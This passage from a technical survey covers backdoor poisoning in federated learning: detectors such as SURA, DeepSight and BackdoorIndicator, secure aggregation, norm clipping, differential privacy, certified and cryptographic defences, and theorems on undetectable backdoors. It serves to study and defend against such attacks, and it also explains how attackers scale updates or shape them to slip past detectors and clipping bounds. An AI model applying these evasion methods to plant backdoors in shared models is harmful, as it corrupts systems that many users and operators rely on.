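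In their defence, ARGUS, the sender's other neighbours search the same model. If the model contains a patch backdoor, they should all find patterns in roughly the same place. If it is clean, the patterns depend on each searcher's own images and look unrelated. A participant rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a similar pattern. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, ARGUS reduced attack success rates from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five percentage points of a defence given the attackers' identities. The first search alone also stopped the backdoors but severely damaged accuracy when participants' data differed.

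A federated server could in principle use the same check by sending each submitted model to several participants, although it would need something like CrowdGuard's hardware to keep the models private. The check would be less useful against a backdoor triggered by green cars, because their colour has no fixed position in the image for the searchers to agree on.

### Random inputs and planted tasks

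DeepSight runs the submitted models on random inputs, so it doesn't need clean data. Training on similar data tends to change models' predictions on these inputs in similar ways. DeepSight groups models by these changes and by the changes to their output layers, which partly reflect the labels each participant trained on. It then discards groups that appear to contain well-trained backdoors. *Venomancer* (2024) tested its new attack against DeepSight using three sets of 20,000 random inputs.

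In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless backdoor in the global model before sending it to the participants for training. It does this by teaching the model to give chosen labels to images unrelated to the main task. Honest training tends to make the model forget these labels, while training another backdoor tends to preserve them, so the server flags returned models that still give the chosen labels reliably. The server needs unrelated images, which are easy to obtain, but no examples from the main task.

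The table compares what these tests need with two methods, MASA and SURA, that make each model worse on purpose and measure its response.

| Method | What it tests | Data needed | Who can see individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy auditing | Each submission | Clean test data | Server |
| BaFFLe | New global model | Validators' own data | Nobody needs to |
| CrowdGuard | Each submission | Validators' own data | Nobody outside the protected hardware |
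| DeepSight | Each submission | Random inputs | Server |
| BackdoorIndicator | Each submission | Images unrelated to the task | Server |
| MASA and SURA | Each submission | Labelled clean data | Server |

### Raising the loss on purpose

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. MASA instead adjusts each submitted model's weights to increase its loss on clean data, a process researchers call unlearning. The server then compares the losses across participants. A backdoored model may classify clean images as well as an honest participant's model, but its loss can rise faster during unlearning. One possible reason is that the backdoor already makes it easier to push the model toward a wrong answer.

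MASA works well with 500 clean images but poorly with ten. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, propose SURA (Screening via Unlearning Response Analysis) to close this gap. For each participant, the server first builds a model to test:

$$\tilde{w}_i = G + \lambda\,\Delta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $G$ is the global model, $\Delta_i$ is the participant's update and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update in the round. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the test model contains 90% of the participant's update and 10% of the average. Mixing in the average makes the models slightly more alike before the test begins.

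The server then takes 12 steps that increase the loss, using the same ten images each time. Reusing the images amplifies small differences between models without requiring more data, but it also causes a measurement problem. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal activity using running averages of its mean and variance. The 12 steps change these averages as well as the weights, and by different amounts in different models. SURA therefore keeps the changed weights but restores the global model's running averages, $b$, before measuring the response:

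$$r_i = \mathcal{L}(\theta_i^{12},\, b) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i^{0},\, b)$$

where $\theta_i^{0}$ and $\theta_i^{12}$ are the weights before and after the 12 steps, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the ten images.

SURA decides which responses are too large using the same robust measure of spread as Neural Cleanse, the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.4826. Suppose the median rise in loss is 0.50 and the median absolute deviation is 0.04. The spread is then $1.4826 \times 0.04 \approx 0.059$. SURA sets its threshold at 2.03 times the spread above the median, so the server would reject any participant whose loss rose by more than about 0.62. It then averages the original updates of the rest.

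Kim and colleagues used runs without attackers to set the threshold so that about 2% of honest participants' scores would exceed it. In a real deployment, the server's operator could not be sure that every participant in such a run was honest. The operator would have to simulate honest participants, which requires data similar to the real participants' data.

### How well ten images work

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 and 20 participants, four of them malicious, who all took part in each of 100 rounds. Kim and colleagues divided the data very unevenly among them, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They tested six attacks, including Neurotoxin, model-replacement scaling and a plain patch backdoor trained as in *BadNets*. The table gives attack success rates for these three and the average for all six.

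| Defence | Clean images | Main-task accuracy | BadNets | Neurotoxin | Scaling | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.27% | 99.69% | 97.70% | 99.90% | 99.32% |
| Attackers known and excluded | – | 52.71% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 43.59% | 99.07% | 93.58% | 0.44% | 81.64% |
| AlignIns | 0 | 51.28% | 33.68% | 0.35% | 33.72% | 11.50% |
| MASA | 10 | 52.47% | 97.29% | 98.33% | 0.32% | 80.14% |
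| MASA | 500 | 52.52% | 0.33% | 0.38% | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| SURA | 10 | 52.43% | 0.38% | 0.51% | 0.35% | 0.53% |

Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, stopped the scaled attack but hardly affected the unscaled ones. MASA with ten images had the same weakness. Stopping model replacement is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle smaller malicious updates. AlignIns's averages come from runs that varied widely, roughly as much as two successes and one complete failure would.

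SURA performed almost as well as excluding the attackers outright, and it used 10 images where MASA needed 500. It caught 95.2% of malicious submissions and rejected 1.65% of honest ones. The choice of images mattered little, as the average attack success rate ranged from 0.4% to 1.0% across four different sets of ten. SURA increased the time per round by 16% compared with no defence, while MASA with 500 images increased it by 48%.

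In a separate comparison with 12 steps, restoring the running averages raised the share of malicious submissions that SURA caught from 84% to 94% and cut the attack success rate from 29% to 0.8%. Catching 84% was not enough in this setting because the remaining malicious submissions could still insert a working backdoor.

SURA did less well when Kim and colleagues applied it, without recalibration, to another dataset and network (CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18). The average attack success rate was 26.13%, which was lower than with MASA (79.55% with ten images and 48.65% with 500), but an attacker would be satisfied with a trigger that works a quarter of the time. Recalibration might improve the result, but they did not report testing this on CIFAR-10.

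The defence also depends on keeping the ten images secret. Kim and colleagues tested attackers who adjusted the malicious update's length, its direction or both to evade SURA. When the attacker didn't have the server's images, all three attacks had success rates below 0.4%. When the attacker knew the exact images, adjusting direction alone had a success rate of only 0.73%, but adjusting direction and length together, which follows the same principle as constrain-and-scale, had a success rate of 94.91%.

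A leak of these images would be serious because SURA uses the same ten throughout training. Different sets worked about equally well, so a server with more images could change the set regularly. But a server with hundreds of spare images would have less need for SURA.

### When attackers are rare

The experiment's false-positive rate looks low partly because one participant in five was malicious. Among 20 submissions, SURA would on average flag 3.8 of the 4 malicious ones and 0.26 of the 16 honest ones, so about 94% of the flagged submissions would be malicious.

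Suppose instead that one participant in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector's error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 submissions, it would on average flag 0.952 malicious ones and $999 \times 0.0165 \approx 16.5$ honest ones. The share of rejected participants who are malicious would be

$$\frac{0.952}{0.952 + 16.5} \approx 5\%$$

so the server would reject about 17 honest participants for each malicious one. Discarding 1.65% of honest updates at random would do little harm. However, the detector may keep rejecting the same people because their data are unusual.

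Requiring two flags before banning someone would help if false flags were independent. The share of banned participants who were malicious would then rise to about 77%. But an honest participant with unusual data is likely to be flagged twice for the same reason.

An attacker using model replacement may need to get past the detector only once, since a single scaled update can insert the backdoor. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of escaping detection, the attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts. The server could ban every device as soon as it is flagged, but that would also ban the 17 honest participants.

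SURA's low attack success rates are compatible with this. Four attackers made 400 submissions over 100 rounds, so at 95.2% recall about 19 would have got through, yet the final attack success rate was at most 1.4% for each of the six attacks. Most of these attacks were unscaled, so averaging diluted the updates that escaped detection, and honest training could erase what remained. Kim and colleagues also measured success only after the last round, so a backdoor that worked briefly mid-training would not have affected the result.

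Scaled updates may also escape detection less often than the overall 4.8%, since they were the easiest to recognise in these experiments, so the figure of 14 attempts is only illustrative. An attacker would probably do better with a moderate scaling factor, large enough for the backdoor to survive averaging but small enough to make the update harder to detect.

### Independent comparisons

The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks, the data and the settings for the defences they compare it with. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues instead tested several detectors under the same conditions. Malicious clients made up 10% of participants and sent unscaled updates whenever the server happened to select them. The table shows results against a fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. Precision is the share of flagged updates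 that were malicious.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 attack success | FEMNIST precision | FEMNIST recall | Honest updates flagged with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.1% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |

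With no defence, the attack succeeded 58.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator and FLAME all made it more successful. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 updates were malicious, so flagging updates at random would have given a precision of about 15%. All three detectors had lower precision than that. They mostly removed honest updates, which gave the remaining malicious ones more weight in the average.

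DeepSight did much better on handwriting, where it caught 93.7% of malicious updates. BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of honest updates when there was no attacker, and training with it from scratch reduced accuracy to 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. That false-positive rate is so high that the detector may have been badly configured for this dataset. But a server operator would also struggle to configure it without knowing which updates were malicious.

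Multi-Krum's results on CIFAR-10 look better than they should because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round. It rejected exactly that many updates, so its precision and recall are always equal. In rounds without attackers, it rejected no updates, so its false-positive rate was necessarily zero. Even with this advantage, it caught only about a quarter of the malicious updates on handwriting data.

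Some attacks defeated all the detectors. One, IBA, trains a generator to produce triggers that exploit the current model. It succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against every detector tested, including BackdoorIndicator, which flagged 99.3% of the malicious updates. Such triggers can work fairly well on a model with no backdoor, so removing malicious updates does not necessarily stop them.

A test can also underestimate the damage if it uses only the attacker's complete trigger. Lian and colleagues found that when malicious participants each train on one piece of a trigger, the best single piece typically works 86% as well as the whole, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. They argue that split training produces several partly working triggers, so a defence needs to be tested against each piece.

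The same defence can look effective in one experiment and ineffective in another. A plain patch backdoor succeeded against Multi-Krum 99.07% of the time in Kim and colleagues' tests, but only 12.2% of the time in Dao and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues used a different dataset, divided the data much more unevenly and had four attackers in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues usually had one or two. Kim and colleagues found that Multi-Krum stopped scaled attacks, but when Dao and colleagues had all the malicious participants submit scaled updates in the same round, ordinary Krum let the backdoor through on CIFAR-10 75.8% of the time. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum selected one of them.

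FLAME's results vary just as widely. It flagged 99.8% of malicious participants on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10 in the *FedSurrogate* experiments, but 11.5% in BackFed. BackFed's detector comparison omits BaFFLe, CrowdGuard, MASA and SURA, and its rules exclude any defence that needs clean data on the server. The near-perfect figures for BaFFLe, CrowdGuard and SURA come from their own designers, and the results for MASA from the designers of a competing defence.

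## What can be done when the server cannot see individual updates?

The server can compare updates or test submitted models only if it has access to each one. Secure aggregation hides them because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. In a word predictor, for example, the changed weights come close to a list of the words the participant has typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, note that someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words. Their protocol gives the server only the sum of the updates.

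A server that sees only the sum of the updates can still check the global model for a backdoor. It can also limit how far any participant can move that model, without identifying who is malicious.

### How the masks cancel

Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

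Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have updates of 3, 5 and 300 for one weight, and Carla is the attacker. They calculate modulo 1,000, so the count returns to 0 after 999. Ann and Ben share the mask 412, Ben and Carla share 87, and Ann and Carla share 650.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | + 412 + 650 | 65 |
| Ben | 5 | − 412 + 87 | 680 |
| Carla | 300 | − 87 − 650 | 563 |

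The three numbers sent add up to 1,308, or 308 modulo 1,000, which is the true sum of the updates. Carla's update is a hundred times Ann's, but the number she sends lies between the other two. Bonawitz and colleagues show that numbers masked this way look completely random apart from their sum.

A real update has millions of entries, and exchanging a separate mask for each would take too much data. Each pair of phones therefore agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into the same long list of masks.

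Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If Ann's phone disappears after the masks are agreed, the masks Ben and Carla share with her no longer cancel. Each phone therefore splits the key behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other participant before sending its update. If enough participants remain, the server can collect their pieces and remove the leftover masks. But if Ann's phone was only slow, her update might arrive after the server has rebuilt her masks, and the server could read it. To prevent this, each phone also adds a private mask. The other participants will help the server remove either Ann's shared masks or her private one, but never both.

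When 1,024 participants each send about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. In a test with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers each, the server needed about two seconds when everyone stayed and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks with only a few others, so the server's workload grows much more slowly with the number of participants.

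### What the server can still check

Secure aggregation rules out every defence that compares submissions or tests them one at a time on the server, including Krum, FLAME and SURA. It also prevents the server from tracing a backdoor to the participant who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection is provably impossible here unless the protocol includes it, and they call adding it a difficult open problem.

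The original protocol doesn't check that an update is reasonable either. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant can send values outside the expected range. The protocol's number range must be large enough to hold the sum of all updates, so with 100 participants, the attacker can send an entry about 100 times as large as any honest one. Model replacement needs roughly this much scaling. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data to detect the result.

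The server can still measure the length of the sum. Suppose 30 honest updates each have length 2 and are at right angles to one another, as the word predictor's updates nearly were. Their sum has length $2\sqrt{30}\approx 11$. If an attacker replaces one of them with an update scaled to length 60, the sum has length 61, and the server could reject the whole round without knowing who sent that update. But an update of length 6 would raise the sum's length only to about 12. Bonawitz and colleagues expect to detect obviously malformed sums and repeat the round with other participants, but not to notice someone who only doubles their values.

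The global model remains available for trigger inversion and for checks such as BaFFLe, in which participants vote on whether its errors have changed.

### Shrinking a scaled update

Norm clipping limits an attacker's influence without deciding who the attacker is. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a bound $S$, it is shortened to length $S$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta \;\leftarrow\; \Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{S}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

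Suppose the server averages 30 updates, and an attacker wants to move the global model by a distance of 2. Averaging divides each update by 30, so the attacker multiplies an update of length 2 by 30, which gives it a length of 60. The table shows how much of that length remains after clipping.

| Bound | Length after clipping | Change in the global model | Share of the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
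| None | 60 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 5% |

Sun and colleagues tested these three bounds on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. One malicious participant appeared in every round and knew the bound. During training, the attacker kept the backdoored model close enough to the global one that the scaled update fit within the bound, so the server would not shrink it.

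A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so this bound left nearly all of them unchanged. A bound of 5 was not enough by itself, but it worked better when the server also added a little random noise to the model. The attack also became harder when it targeted more people's handwriting, partly because honest participants had more correctly labelled examples to repair the model with.

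Sun and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the bound or the noise. They also note that their attack may not be the strongest, since an attacker could search directly for the most damaging update of the permitted length.

### Backdoors that fit within the bound

The following year, edge-case attacks, which use rare inputs such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, got past norm clipping, which seemed to contradict Sun and colleagues' result. The attackers in both cases had trained within the clipping bound, so that could not explain the difference.

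Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, attribute the difference to how common the targeted inputs are. They tested common targets, such as ordinary 7s and green cars, and rare ones, such as European-style 7s and Southwest planes. In the single-shot attacks on common targets, one malicious participant scaled an update by 30 for digits or by 100 for CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked without clipping, but it failed with clipping bounds of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10, even for three attackers who adapted to the bound. One used Neurotoxin, and another simulated future training rounds to find an update that would survive them.

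A malicious participant in every round was harder to stop. Without a bound, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time on digits and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. Against the attacker who simulated future rounds, the server needed a bound of 1 for digits, while 5 was still enough for CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy hardly changed in either case. The digit experiments used the same number of participants as Sun and colleagues did but a different network, so the bounds of 1 and 3 aren't directly comparable. Still, a server operator probably shouldn't choose a bound by testing it against only one attack.

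Norm bounds had limited effect on the rare targets. Photographs and text contain many rare kinds of example, and a model has to learn them from the few participants who have them. If the bound is loose enough for one person to teach the model what a Southwest plane looks like, it is probably also loose enough for an attacker to teach it the wrong label, and few honest updates will correct the mistake.

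Norm clipping therefore works well against the original form of model replacement, including the green-car backdoor, but it protects much less against an attacker who accepts a rare trigger and can take part repeatedly.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise so that changing one participant's data hardly changes the distribution of possible models. It was developed to protect privacy, but it also limits how much any one participant can influence the model. A formal privacy guarantee requires much stronger noise than Sun and colleagues' defence uses.

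Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this approach on their word predictor with 1,000 participants per round. The server sends the clipping bound to every participant, so the attacker scaled the malicious updates to fit just within it. The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 people. Some backdoor sentences worked much better than others. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the bound of 15 used in the noise experiments, so the noise results cover only the other five.

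Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the attack moves the submitted model further from the global model. With a noise level of 0.1, the backdoor still worked 25% of the time.

Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. However, 5% of a round's participants is a large share. If the server picks participants at random, an attacker would need to control about 4,000 of the 83,293 users to expect 50 in a round of 1,000. Without clipping, about eight users were enough for 50% success. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first describes a single round and the second an average over 100, but the attacker evidently needed far more users with clipping.

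### A guarantee for small triggers

These experiments show only that particular attacks failed. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical guarantee. In each round, the server averages the updates, then clips the whole global model to a maximum length and adds noise. Because the clipping and noise are applied after averaging, the method doesn't require access to individual updates.

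When training ends, the server makes 1,000 copies of the model with different random noise, and the copies vote on each input. If the vote is decisive enough, CRFL certifies that the winning label would have been the same without the backdoor in the training data. The certificate holds only for triggers up to a certain size, measured by how far they change an input. If all the attackers behave alike, this size is proportional to

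$$\frac{\sigma}{k\,w\,\gamma\,q}\sqrt{-\log\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, $k$ is the number of attackers, $w$ is each attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the scaling factor and $q$ is the poisoned share of their data. The winning label receives at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the runner-up at most $p_B$. The certified trigger size is about 7.5 times as large for a vote of 70% to 10% as for a vote of 50% to 40%. Doubling the scaling factor halves the certified size. Adding participants improves the guarantee by lowering $w$, but an attacker can cancel this benefit by raising $\gamma$ in proportion.

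The proof has to assume limits on the number of attackers and on how much they scale their updates, because the server can't measure either. It also assumes that all the attackers act in the same round and then behave honestly, which excludes the repeated attacks that are hardest to clip. It requires a convex loss function, which has no local minima worse than the global one. Deep networks don't have convex losses, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest treating a rare image as a change to the whole input, but a change that large could easily exceed the certified size.

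Stronger noise allows certified robustness to larger triggers but lowers accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10, while plain averaging and norm clipping both reached 86.6%.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't shorten them by norm clipping. It can ask participants to clip their own updates, but an attacker will ignore the request. Participants could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their updates are short enough without revealing them. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one such proof would require more resources than their entire protocol.

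Lycklama and colleagues made this more practical with a system called RoFL. Each participant sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the values in the update without revealing them, and a proof that those values lie within the permitted range. The proofs can limit either the update's total length or its largest entry. Their size grows only logarithmically with the number of values to check, and the server can verify many at once. The server can also add the commitments together without opening them, so they work with the masks used in secure aggregation. Lycklama and colleagues report that RoFL can handle models as large as those in real federated deployments.

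A length limit suits this approach because it can be checked on each update separately. Krum would have to compare every hidden update with the others, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the general cryptographic methods for this too resource-intensive to be practical. Using several servers that don't share information would take fewer resources, but participants would have to trust the servers not to collude.

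The proof also doesn't show how the update changes the model's behavior. An attacker can produce a valid proof for a malicious update if its norm is small enough, so RoFL has the same weakness against rare triggers as ordinary clipping.

### Training inside trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments, the protected processor areas that CrowdGuard uses, offer another way to check participants' contributions without revealing them to the server's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google now uses to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The system builds on a design from *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024).

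Phones in this system upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to process the data. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The programs train the model on Google's servers and output only results meant to be anonymous.

A malicious participant then no longer chooses the learning rate or the final weights, and has no update to scale. Unless the hardware or software fails, model replacement in its original form should be impossible, which leaves the attacker with data poisoning. Hardware on the participants' side can have a similar effect. Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL, which can check what code a participant ran before accepting the update. Neither approach stops participants from supplying mislabelled examples.

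The program inside the hardware could also run a backdoor detector, since it can read every participant's data. Daly and colleagues describe no such detector, although this doesn't prove that none runs. Because the program is published, outsiders, including attackers, could probably see any method that compares participants. Google can load some settings and some processing of individual users' data privately, which might keep a detector's thresholds secret. Identifying a suspicious phone would be harder, because the program is supposed to release only anonymous results.

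The system does limit participants' influence through differential privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a new English model matched the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Its privacy budget, which measures how much a model could reveal about one phone, was one third as large. This suggests that strong noise need not ruin a word predictor trained with 6,500 phones per round, but the test did not measure resistance to backdoors. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses.

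Google's earlier system used secure aggregation with differential privacy. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, deployed applications in 2021 combined updates only by plain averaging.

### How many participants would be malicious?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning exaggerates the threat to real systems. Some attacks assume that 25% of participants are malicious. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million phones. They consider shares of 0.1% or less more realistic for large deployments and find that simple defences are enough against shares that small.

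But they tested untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower accuracy on all inputs. Without a defence, malicious updates from 0.01% of participants lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. With robust averaging methods, malicious updates from even 1% of participants usually lowered it by less than one percentage point. A backdoor attacker needs to change far fewer answers and doesn't want to lower overall accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues also consider untargeted attacks easier to notice, because the server can see that the model isn't improving.

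The share of participants an attacker must control to plant a backdoor depends heavily on the defence. Without clipping, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01%, a share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. With clipping, Sun and colleagues' attack weakened below 1%, and the attack in the differential-privacy test needed about 5%. Google trained its English model on data from 11.8 million phones, of which 1% is 118,000 and 5% is 590,000. These thresholds come from much smaller experiments and may not transfer, but they suggest that a casual attacker would have little chance.

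Later attacks needed fewer malicious updates. In the largest Neurotoxin test, which also used clipping, one malicious update in 2,000 could insert a lasting backdoor. But that attack needs malicious participants to appear repeatedly. In Google's English model, a phone's data contributed to at most three of 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart, so an attacker would need many phones to keep sending malicious updates.

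The argument about small shares of compromised participants doesn't apply to federated learning among hospitals or banks. In a group of 20 hospitals, one compromised member is 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks in these settings unlikely because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software.

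## Is it proven that backdoors cannot be detected?

Researchers have proved results about particular models, attackers and detectors, but no theorem could show that every backdoor escapes detection, because detectors already find many. Wang and colleagues published three theorems about particular cases alongside their edge-case backdoors, which activate on rare but valid inputs. The strongest results come from cryptography, beginning with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

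### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who could fool a model with adversarial examples could instead fool it on unmodified inputs by making a limited change to its weights.

The attacker changes a single layer, replacing its weights $W$ with $W'$. The new weights must keep the layer's output the same for every ordinary input and, for every backdoor input, give the output that $W$ produced for an adversarial version of that input. The later layers then receive values they have already handled, so the network gives its usual answers on ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer on backdoor inputs.

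These conditions are linear equations in the new weights. They have a solution if the values entering the layer are linearly independent across examples, meaning that no example's values are a weighted sum of the others'. For a fully connected network whose weight matrices have norm at most 1, the smallest solution satisfies

$$\|W'-W\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change needed to make any of the $k$ backdoor inputs adversarial, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of values entering the layer. $\rho$ approaches zero as the examples become harder to tell apart. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 2, a backdoor for 25 inputs needs a change to the layer of at most 0.25. For 784 inputs, the number of Southwest Airlines plane pictures the attacker has, the limit is 1.4, which is more than the norm of the layer.

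The proof also gives a lower bound on the size of the change, which has to be large if a backdoor input and an ordinary input give the layer almost the same values but must produce different outputs. This supports choosing rare inputs as triggers.

Linear independence is hard to satisfy. A layer would need at least 50,000 inputs to satisfy it for all the CIFAR-10 training images. A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted that the condition holds in practice, because activity inside real networks tends to be highly correlated. Backdoors may still exist when the condition fails, but this theorem does not guarantee them.

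Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That is true for a defender who wants to guarantee that no backdoored model exists near the current one. The theorem doesn't apply to a federated server's problem, which is to find out whether the model it has received is backdoored.

A malicious participant couldn't use the construction directly either, because the equations involve every other participant's examples. The participant would also have to scale up the result. With a scaling factor of 100, a change of 0.25 would become 25, and norm clipping would shrink it.

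### Comparing a model with the right answers

In the next theorem, the defender has a reference function $g$ that returns the right answer for every input, and must decide whether a network $f$ differs from $g$ on any input. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem from that family. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Wang and colleagues turn the list into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each clause, a few units output 1 if the inputs satisfy it and 0 if they don't. A final unit adds up the $m$ clause outputs, subtracts $m-1$ and replaces any negative result with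 zero.

With three clauses, inputs that satisfy all of them give $3-2=1$, and inputs that satisfy two give $2-2=0$. Fractional inputs such as 0.7 cannot give a nonzero output when the clauses have no solution, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the final output. If the reference function is zero everywhere, the network differs from it exactly when the clauses have a solution. Any method that could always detect a difference could therefore solve 3-SAT.

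NP-hardness describes the worst case. No efficient method can be right about every network unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. But a detector could still be right about nearly all the networks that attackers produce, and the theorem does not establish how often those are hard.

The task also differs somewhat from backdoor detection. It requires a function that gives the right answer for every image, which no server has, and a server that had one wouldn't need to train a model. Any model that makes a mistake would fail this check, including a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy, so failing it is not evidence of a backdoor. These limits apply to a federated global model as much as to any other network.

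### A region too small to find

For their last theorem, Wang and colleagues construct two networks that are supposed to differ only in a tiny region, so that gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Each input has $n$ coordinates, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with mean $\bar{x}$. One network outputs $\max(\bar{x}-1,\,0)$, which is always zero. The other outputs $\max(\bar{x}-\tfrac12,\,0)$, which is positive when the mean exceeds one half. They call the region where $\bar{x}\ge\tfrac12$ the backdoor and say its probability is at most $e^{-n/2}$.

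This step is wrong. The mean is distributed symmetrically around one half, so half of all inputs fall in the region, and a defender who tried inputs at random would need about two attempts to find it. The proof cites Hoeffding's inequality, which for these inputs is

$$P\left(\bar{x}\ge\tfrac12+t\right)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

In the printed construction, $t$ is zero, so the inequality only bounds the probability by 1. The full proof in the appendix has the same mistake, and none of the three NeurIPS reviews mentions it.

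Raising the threshold from one half to three quarters fixes the proof. Then $t=\tfrac14$, and the probability is at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about four in a million for 100 coordinates and less than $10^{-166}$ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Outside the region, both networks output zero and have zero gradient, so a search that starts from a random input almost certainly finds no direction to move in. The networks still differ on an input of all ones, where one outputs 0 and the other outputs 0.25.

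Even the repaired theorem covers only a narrow kind of search. The backdoored network is a single unit with equal positive weights, so anyone who reads the weights can see that its output is highest when every input is 1. The gradient is zero only because the network outputs exactly zero almost everywhere. A real classifier's scores usually vary from input to input, which gives trigger inversion a gradient to follow. Yan and colleagues found that aggressive training can flatten the area around a trigger, but that is an experimental result about certain models.

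A reviewer also questioned the uniform distribution. If every pixel took a random value, almost every image would be noise, and all the world's photographs would fill a tiny part of the space. A region can therefore be exponentially small in this sense and still contain every picture of an ordinary car. Another reviewer asked whether the edge cases in the experiments were that rare. Southwest planes, for example, are missing from CIFAR-10 but easy to find online.

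### A backdoor that needs a key

Goldwasser and colleagues build backdoors from problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. Cryptographers look for such problems because an encryption scheme would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to break.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company controls the whole training process and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

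Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's models from honestly trained ones. Suppose a test $A$ outputs 1 when it considers a model backdoored. For a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ and an honest model $h$, the definition requires

$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. On these models, every efficient detector would have an AUC of about 0.5, the same as guessing.

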